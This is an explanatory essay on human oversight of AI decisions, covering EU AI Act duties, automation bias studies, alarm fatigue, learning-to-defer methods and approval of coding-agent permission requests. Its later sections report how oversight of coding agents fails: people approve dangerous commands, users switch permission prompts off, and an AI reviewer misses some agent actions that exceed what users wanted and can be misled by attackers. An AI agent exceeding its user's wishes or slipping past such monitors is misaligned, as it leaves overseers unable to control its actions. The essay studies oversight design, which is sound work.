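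The organisation using the system has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that following the system's instructions for use may present a risk covered by the Act. It must also generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A designer therefore has to give the overseer a working way to reject an output, and to keep records detailed enough to reconstruct what happened.

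Neither article sets a confidence threshold, an acceptable error rate or a minimum time for each review. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is easier to achieve than ensuring they resist it. The law also does not specify whether a person approves each decision or monitors the system and intervenes.

Remote biometric identification is an exception, because an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Either person can therefore block a false match, and checking separately helps keep their judgements independent. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

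### Who is responsible after a handoff?

A handoff is meant to transfer responsibility along with the case, but people disagree about whether it can do so when the expert lacks the time or information to judge the case.

One argument in favour is that someone has to be accountable for the decision. An expert who won't have to answer for a case has less reason to study it, and someone who signs without checking could have refused to sign. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal US accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, when the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* argues that, under the Act, if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the instructions for doing so.

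The opposing argument is that the organisation controls the expert's working conditions. If a reviewer receives 240 cases in an eight-hour shift, she has two minutes for each. If a proper review takes ten minutes, she can do only 48. The people who set the threshold and staffing have made it impossible for her to review the other 192 properly, even if she is held responsible for all 240.

The Autopilot case also supports this side. In the weeks before the fatal accident, Tesla's president tested the system and wrote that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. US safety regulators later concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Kahn and colleagues recount a more extreme case, the UK Post Office scandal, in which 736 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted for errors made by a faulty accounting system.

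The second argument is stronger where the organisation could have foreseen the problem, but it doesn't excuse an expert who had enough time and information and failed to use them. The FAA regulation makes the airline responsible for operational control even though the captain and dispatcher are jointly responsible for planning and releasing the flight. An organisation that uses AI could likewise hold an expert responsible for her judgement while remaining responsible for the threshold, her workload and the information she receives.

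For this to work, the expert needs to be able to accept a case or return it because she lacks the time, information or authority to decide it. Until she accepts, the organisation remains responsible, and the default applies if the deadline passes. Some experts may return hard cases to avoid blame, so the organisation needs to record the reason for each return and send the case to someone else. If many experts return cases for the same reason, that is evidence that the handoff rule needs to change.

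## Do experts still judge for themselves once the AI has answered?

An expert can take responsibility for a case only if she judges it herself, but the AI has often answered before the case reaches her. Automation bias can then cause two kinds of error. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the AI didn't flag it. In an error of commission, she follows the AI's wrong advice even though other available evidence contradicts it.

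### Silence and wrong prompts

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

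The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

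Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid's correct prompts led to about 11 more correct responses, and its failures led to about 6 fewer. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the results should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpits, but the aid would have done more harm than good only if an error caused by its failures was nearly twice as bad as an ordinary one.

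Professionals are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

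These results show that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's care depended on these readings. The study also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions raising the scores rather than wrong ones lowering them.

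*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI. On brain scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as normal without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. Each group had only 30 ratings per condition, so the study is weak evidence that experience gives full protection. Some airline pilots in the flight-planning experiments accepted a poor route despite having thousands of hours of experience.

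Experts can be misled when the AI flags nothing, too. Sánchez reports a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, if a handoff rule has experts check the cases an AI has passed as normal, they may catch fewer of its misses than their unaided accuracy would suggest.

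### When a language model gives doctors wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Their 2026 preprint is titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

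Physicians who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the three sound recommendations did no harm, the average loss on the three faulty ones was about 28 points. That average includes physicians who never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted the model.

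The researchers wrote those errors themselves, whereas *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a 2026 trial, examined errors the model made and had a more reassuring result. General cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications. Cardiologists usually caught them, and those who used the model made fewer errors overall. But the cardiologists often described the fabrications as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, and the 6.5% excludes any errors they overlooked.

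Some of this susceptibility has little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Too little weight on good advice

Experiments that measure only the effect of wrong advice can't show how often people reject good advice. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

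Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It also reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found that people distrusted or overrode algorithmic advice even after learning it was more accurate than they were. Highly trained experts did this the most.

If people give an AI's advice nearly the same weight however accurate it is, they can follow bad advice too often and good advice too rarely. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which laypeople used a model to predict the outcomes of speed dates. Their answers agreed with the model's about 75% of the time when they were told it was 60% accurate, and only 82% of the time when they were told it was 95% accurate. Telling people to trust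 an AI less would therefore reduce their errors with a poor system but increase them with a good one.

### Measuring what the AI's answer does to accuracy

The threshold for a fallible expert, 1 − e − c/L, uses the expert's error rate, e. But that rate may depend on whether she sees the AI's answer and how confident that answer is. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measures this directly.

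Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), which is 80% when x is 0.8 or 0.2. Let V(x) be the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing x. To maximise accuracy, the AI should decide the cases where max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), and a person should decide the rest.

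V already includes any effect on accuracy of people ignoring the AI, copying it or no longer looking for evidence, so the designer doesn't need to know why V has the value it has. But the method assumes that V depends only on the probability a person sees, not on how the designer selected the case or worded the message.

V also determines how much to reveal. Suppose the AI gives half the statements in a batch a probability of 0.3 and the other half 0.7. The designer can show people each statement's probability or only the average, 0.5. Showing each probability is better if the average of V(0.3) and V(0.7) is higher than V(0.5). If V is convex (curves upwards), revealing the exact probability never reduces accuracy. If people check much less carefully when the AI is confident, V may not be convex, and a vaguer message can then work better.

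### The fact-checking experiment

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. They saw a probability from GPT-4o for each statement and could also search the web. GPT-4o had no internet access. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20.

People were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 73.3%, but each did better on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 0.5, which is no better than a guess, people were right 62% of the time. When the probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been right more often if they had copied the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave a probability of 0.5. The estimated V was still approximately convex, so this drop in effort wasn't large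 enough to justify hiding the AI's assessment.

The researchers used V to predict the accuracy of five policies, and in September 2024 they tested the predictions on new participants:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI settles confident cases, people see its assessment of the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI settles confident cases, people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
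| People decide everything and see the AI's exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI's assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and sends the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's assessment of those uncertain cases added 0.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. V is nearly flat in that range, so knowing whether the AI's figure is 0.45 or 0.6 hardly helps a person. If people must decide every case, seeing the AI's assessment adds about 3.5 points.

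Participants underused the AI mainly because they were too sure of themselves. When they reported that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add an estimated 0.1.

Agarwal and colleagues also projected the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, it was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. But their help would add only about 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy alone, down from 2.3 with GPT-4o. If people saw Sol's assessment and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

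These policies don't account for the time people spend checking. Each extra correct answer takes about 20 human checks with GPT-4o and about 35 with Sol. If avoiding an error is worth 20 checks, as in the earlier example, checking Sol's uncertain cases isn't worthwhile on average.

The projection assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. Nobody has tested this with new participants. The answer key is also imperfect. When the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels.

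### Do lay fact-checkers stand for experts?

Agarwal and colleagues compare the fact-checkers in their study with professional radiologists from an earlier one. For each group, they report the weight people gave to the AI's probability and to their own, with both probabilities expressed as log odds. Someone who combined two independent pieces of evidence correctly would give each a weight of 1. The fact-checkers gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6, while the radiologists gave the AI only 0.26 and their own evidence 0.87.

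Suppose a disease is equally likely to be present or absent before any evidence is considered. The AI then gives a 90% probability that it is present, while the doctor's own evidence points to 30%. Combined correctly, these give 79%. The fact-checkers' weights would give 60% and the radiologists' 46%, so the typical radiologist would overrule the AI. The researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice.

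Experts may therefore make even less use of a good AI's advice than laypeople do. They may also contribute much more on uncertain cases. When the AI can only guess, a doctor who has examined the patient could be right far more than 62% of the time, which would make a handoff more valuable than projected for Sol. The finding that the AI's assessment is almost useless on uncertain cases may not apply to experts either. In the earlier study, withholding the AI's prediction from radiologists improved their accuracy on some cases.

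The method is more likely than the numbers to apply in other settings. A hospital could estimate V from its own records of cases in which clinicians saw a calibrated score, counting a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm. It would still have to check that V holds after the policy changes, because the assumption can fail when the expert and the AI rely on the same evidence. Experts may also judge differently when the mix of cases changes, as people did in the galaxy-sorting experiment.

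### Remedies and their measured effects

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference, and neither did telling students they must verify the aid's instructions or displaying "Verify" with each one. Training students about the specific errors people make with automated aids cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but didn't reduce omission errors. The result for pairs suggests that two reviewers looking at the same AI output may not judge independently.

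The evidence for general training is weaker. The physicians in Qazi's trial had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and the AI's wrong advice still misled them. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it.

Making people accountable is another common proposal. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

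Explanations help only if they make an error easier to see. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping a clinician tell right answers from wrong ones. The format of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a model's standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, though neither difference was statistically significant. Ethical Psychology (2026) quotes a systematic review of 74 studies that lists other helpful design choices, including giving people information instead of a recommendation and attaching an up-to-date confidence level to the advice.

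Designers can also ask the expert for a judgement before she sees the AI's. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases alone and then saw diagnoses from a language model. Their scores rose significantly, and the differences between junior and senior physicians disappeared. But no group saw the model's diagnoses first, so the study measures the value of the advice and provides little evidence about whether seeing it second matters.

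If experts judge before seeing the AI's answer, there is at least a record of what the AI changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI. When residents changed a rating, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. When only their confidence changed, they mainly cited trust in the AI. Changes in confidence alone are more worrying, because the resident may feel surer without having seen anything new.

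The strictest remedy is to withhold the AI's answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading by two people. Because the radiologists don't know the AI's result, the lack of a flag can't reassure them, and a wrong score can't influence their first reading. But people still have to read every mammogram.

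A handoff system can save that work by withholding the AI's answer only on the cases it hands over. In the fact-checking experiment, this lost at most 0.2 points. The expert would still receive the facts of the case and the reason for the handoff, such as a missing test result. But withholding the answer doesn't help with cases that the AI confidently settles but gets wrong, because the expert never receives them.

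### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded from the experimental evidence that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they give the public a false sense of security about faulty systems and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the people overseeing the algorithms. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to approve the system before the agency could use it.

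The experiments may overstate the size of the effects, since they contain far more AI errors than real systems produce, and the cardiologists caught most of the fabrications they faced. But lower error rates don't necessarily make oversight easier, because a reviewer who has seen a system be right hundreds of times has less reason to check it the next time.

A stronger reply is that people do add accuracy on cases where the AI is uncertain, as the fact-checkers did. This supports a handoff rule that sends people those cases. But the fact-checkers did worse than the AI on its confident assessments, so the reply is a poor defence of a law that relies on people to notice when a confident system is wrong, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly does.

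Oversight can serve purposes other than accuracy. A tenant facing eviction may have a right to explain her situation to someone with the power to change the decision, even if that person makes no fewer errors than the algorithm. An organisation can keep a person in the process for this reason, but it shouldn't count on that person to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

None of these replies provides the evidence Green demands that a particular form of oversight works. Sánchez suggests studying how often clinicians override an AI, but cautions that a rate near zero could mean either that they accept whatever the AI says or that the AI is accurate. Comparing clinicians' accuracy with and without the AI, on cases with known answers, would distinguish the two.

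### Loss of skill

Experts may become less able to oversee an AI after they start working with it. Sánchez reviews Budzyń and colleagues' study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI detection, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study had no control group, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the decline. It also can't show whether any loss of skill would last.

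Those doctors were still performing colonoscopies, but a handoff rule takes cases away from the expert. The nurse in the invented clinic no longer sees most of the ordinary messages that could remind her what a harmless symptom looks like. Sánchez's search found no other direct evidence on loss of skill, so the effect of handling fewer cases still has to be inferred.

If such a loss occurs, a cost-based threshold could make it worse. As with a tired reviewer, the best threshold falls when the expert's error rate rises, so the system sends her fewer cases and she gets even less practice. Each adjustment minimises cost at her current level of skill, but the formula leaves out the value of what she would learn from the cases.

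A designer can counter this by giving the expert some cases that the AI would normally settle, without showing her its answer. Letting her judgement decide these cases would be expensive. With the costs and error rate from the earlier example, a case on which the AI is 97% sure costs 0.6 if the AI settles it and 3 if it is handed to the expert. If the AI's answer stands and the expert's is only for practice, the extra cost is only 1, for her time. When the two disagree, a colleague can look at the case before anyone acts on it. These cases can also provide the regular checks of unaided performance that Sánchez proposes, although nobody yet knows how often an expert would need them.

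## What happens when too many cases are escalated?

A few extra cases may keep an expert in practice, but a rule that escalates too many cases fills her day with false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are dangerous and an alarm has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 dangerous cases and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only one alert in 12 is real. If each review takes five minutes, the expert spends 90 hours on alerts, including more than 82 on false ones.

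Making the alarm more sensitive would hardly increase the share of alerts that are real. Even if it caught all 100 dangerous cases, that share would be only 9%. To raise it to half at the original sensitivity, the designer would have to increase specificity to about 99.1%, so that the alarm flagged only 90 safe cases.

### Alarms in hospitals

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

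The best-known test of a hospital prediction alarm is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021). It checked a model from Epic, an electronic health records company, against about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays. At the threshold tested, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A lower threshold would have caught more sepsis cases but raised even more false alarms.

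Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Kamran and colleagues (2024) also reported, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, that the original version did about as well as chance when they counted only the scores from before clinicians had recognised the illness. An alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered treatment may count as correct in the statistics, but it still takes up her time.

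### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

People can miss rare targets even when they aren't tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. They tended to stop searching sooner when they seldom found anything.

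Lowering an alarm's threshold therefore lengthens the queue and makes real cases easier to miss. If the designer in the opening example raises sensitivity to 95% and specificity falls to 80%, reviewers get 2,075 alerts instead of 1,080, and the share of alerts that are real drops from about 8% to less than 5%.

The effect may differ between tasks. The volunteers who sorted galaxies did worse on the common type rather than the rare one. Adding cases with known answers to the queue lets a designer measure the effect and also makes real targets seem less rare. The extra cases take time, so this works best when the queue is short.

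### Approving what a coding agent asks

Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, can make frequent requests for permission to run commands or change files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed, so letting either one block a command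 would have raised the block rate to just 89.6%.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting her own work, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, the result gives little support for relying on individual approvals.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, although people who click through requests quickly may also reach the fiftieth sooner. Shorter sessions alone would not have fixed the problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

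Some users respond to frequent approval requests by switching them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. Requiring approval for every action can therefore result in less oversight than requiring it only for serious ones.

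### What a high override rate doesn't prove

A high override rate can result from correct decisions, so it isn't proof of fatigue. In the opening example, a reviewer who never made a mistake would dismiss 990 of 1,080 alerts, or 92%. Clinicians who correctly judged every patient flagged in the Michigan sepsis test would dismiss 88%.

High approval rates are just as ambiguous. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate AI agent at OpenAI that reviews a coding agent's requests. The reviewing agent cannot get tired, but it still approves about 99% of requests because almost all of them are harmless.

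To detect fatigue, an organisation has to compare a reviewer's decisions with the correct answers, ideally on similar cases early and late in a shift. A falling catch rate on planted cases is much better evidence than a high override rate. Differences in rejection rates between types of request can also hint at fatigue. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

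Treating approvals as a record of what people want is also risky. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests. Participants' decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. Time pressure and trust also affected how closely they checked. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. A system that learns from careless approvals may stop requesting approval for the actions that most need checking.

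### How volume changes the threshold

Overload also changes which cases are worth escalating. In the earlier example, where an error costs 20 and a review costs 1, the threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.75 if a heavier workload raises the expert's error rate from 10% to 20%.

The AI should then keep a case it is 80% sure about, because deciding the case itself has an expected loss of 4, while sending it to the overloaded expert has a loss of 5.

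Lowering the threshold reduces the workload, which in turn affects the error rate. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day, with the AI's confidence spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Reviewers err on 10% of cases as long as they get no more than 500 a day, and their error rate then rises by one percentage point for every 20 extra cases. These invented figures give the following daily costs:

| Threshold | Cases reviewed | Reviewers' error rate | Total cost |
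|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | | 5,000 |
| 0.75 | 500 | 10% | 2,750 |
| 0.80 | 600 | 15% | 3,200 |
| 0.85 | 700 | 20% | 3,950 |

A manager who measured the reviewers' accuracy on a quiet day would choose 0.85 and expect a total cost of 2,550. The actual cost would be 3,950, because the extra cases make the reviewers less accurate on all 700.

Updating the threshold every day from the latest error rate wouldn't solve this. After a day at 0.85, the manager would measure an error rate of 20% and lower the threshold to 0.75. After a day at 0.75, she would measure 10% and raise it again. At 0.80, the formula would return the same threshold, but that setting still costs 450 more than the best one.

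The formula goes wrong because it includes the cost of reviewing one case but not that case's effect on the others. In this example, the manager should stop at 500 reviews a day, where the error rate starts to rise. In practice, she would have to measure reviewers' accuracy at several workloads to find that point.

### Deferring to an expert who gets tired

Experts' accuracy can change considerably within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was about 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Learned deferral methods usually don't account for such changes, but two of those mentioned earlier do.

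FALCON, the system in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to assign each case to the AI or the expert. It bases the assignment on the case itself and the number of cases the expert has already handled in the session. It receives a reward when the decision on the case is right, whether the AI or the expert made it. A penalty that adjusts during training keeps the share of cases sent to the expert within chosen limits.

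Each handoff adds one case to the expert's workload and so affects her accuracy on later cases. Unlike methods that consider each case separately, FALCON can therefore learn to save her attention for the cases where it will help most.

The researchers simulated experts whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls. In one example, accuracy starts at 90% and peaks at 100% once the expert has handled 5% of the session's cases. It falls to 85% by the time the expert has handled 37.5% of them and eventually levels off near 70%.

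FALCON outperformed four other deferral methods on four sets of images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, its accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage was 74.0%, against 71.0% for the next best method. It led by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points on the other three sets. In further tests on CIFAR-100 without retraining, FALCON led by 4.2 points when the expert tired rapidly and by 2.5 when she stayed accurate.

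One test took a fatigue pattern from real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and applied it to a simulated expert looking at images of colon tissue. The simulation also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery before the next session, so FALCON can't learn when a break would be worthwhile.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (November 2026) instead uses the expert's recent record to decide whether to defer. The decision is made by a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. The network receives the current case and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. When the AI settles a case, the network receives no new information about the expert and keeps the last known result.

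The researchers first tested this on photographs, using simulated experts whose accuracy changed as it had in three real annotators. The method raised the whole system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% with the expert modeled on the first annotator, from 91.5% to 93.7% with the second, and from 93.9% to 94.8% with the third. When the researchers then replayed 200 real answers from each annotator, the gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points), but the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

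Most of the improvement came from patterns that the system had learned in training. Withholding all feedback on the expert's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. A simpler version, with a separate deferral rule for each position in the sequence, did about as well as the recurrent network. An organisation whose experts tire in a regular way might therefore get much of the benefit by changing the threshold on a schedule.

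Recent feedback was more useful when the expert departed from her usual pattern. It added as much as 0.58 points when her accuracy unexpectedly fell by 15 points. But if the system then sends her very few cases, it may not detect her recovery, so the researchers suggest still deferring an occasional case to her as a test. They also warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for deferral decisions.

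The method also did better than ordinary deferral in a test on chest X-rays. But the radiologist was simulated, and the researchers deliberately exaggerated the changes in her accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much a hospital would gain. Unlike FALCON, the method doesn't account for handoffs themselves making the expert tired.

### Counting the time spent waiting

Even experts who never tire can receive more cases than they can review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers. That is four million posts per reviewer each month. People may continue to see a harmful post while it waits for review.

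Platforms commonly send a post to reviewers when its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that this creates long queues at busy times and leaves reviewers with spare time at quiet ones. The thresholds also use only the average harm of similar posts, which is a poor guide to how much a review would help.

Suppose half the posts in one category do 1 unit of harm an hour and the other half bring 1 unit of benefit. The average is zero, so these posts are borderline. Keeping them all or removing them all is worse than judging each one correctly, by an average of 0.5 units per post per hour. In a second category, 20% of posts do 10 units of harm an hour and 80% bring 5 units of benefit. The AI should keep these posts if nobody reviews them, but the harmful ones still do 2 units of harm an hour, averaged over all posts in the category. Reviewing a post in the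 second category therefore does four times as much good, although the category's average is further from the borderline.

Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID, multiplies this hourly loss by the number of hours the post will be visible and by a fixed weight. It sends the post to review only if the number of similar posts already waiting is no higher than the result. If a post stays visible for 24 hours and the weight is 0.25, the limit is 3 waiting posts for the first category and 12 for the second.

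The researchers compare BACID's average loss with that of an ideal policy that has the same review capacity. They prove that the gap between the two grows at most in proportion to the square root of the longest time a post stays in view. For a system that uses only AI or sends every post to people, the gap can grow in proportion to that time. If posts stay in view four times as long, the limit on BACID's gap doubles, while the other systems' gap can quadruple.

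A second version learns the costs while it operates. It reserves one priority place in the queue for a post whose review would help the AI decide on similar posts later. A system that counted only the benefit to the current post might never collect the reviews it needs to learn from. The mathematical model assumes reviewers always recognise a post's true harm, and the numerical tests used simulated queues.

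The queue-based threshold from Saketos and colleagues applies to questions that a language model answers. In their main experiments, they assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a review, and 0.03 to each round of waiting. One question arrives per round, and the experts finish a review in 35% of rounds.

If there is no wait, the system should defer when the AI's chance of being right is below 0.75. A question that joins the queue behind four others waits about 13 rounds on average, which adds a penalty of 0.40 for deferring it. This lowers the threshold to 0.35, and counting the delay it causes for later questions lowers the threshold further.

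The researchers tested the method on mathematics and medical questions with small Qwen models. When the experts couldn't finish every review immediately, it generally had much lower costs than methods that ignored the queue. It remained competitive when the experts could keep up.

The medical questions also showed how much calibration matters. The confidence score was the share of 20 generated answers that agreed, but when all 20 agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. The researchers measured each method's excess loss compared with the best possible policy. Treating the scores as true probabilities led to 20 to 65 times the excess loss of the best learning method.

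Saketos and colleagues simulated the queue and assumed that experts are always right. A busy hospital would need to consider both waiting time and the drop in reviewers' accuracy as they work, but the two queue-aware methods leave out the drop in accuracy, and the two fatigue-aware methods leave out waiting time.

### Simpler ways to reduce the load

Designers can also sort cases into tiers, so that people see only the most serious. Anthropic's coding agent allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and actions the user has approved in advance. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later. Everything else goes to an automated check.

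An AI reviewer can reduce the number of approval requests that users get from a coding agent. In an example that Trębacz and colleagues give from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within a restricted area and needed no approval. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user got three requests instead of 720.

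The benefit of automated review depends on what the reviewer misses. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, so nearly a tenth would have gone ahead unseen. Trębacz and colleagues also found that attackers could mislead the reviewer. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Another option is to prevent unnecessary requests. OpenAI recommends that users who see too many routine requests first change the boundary that triggers them. This is safer than teaching a reviewer to approve them all, because the reviewer can stay strict about other requests.

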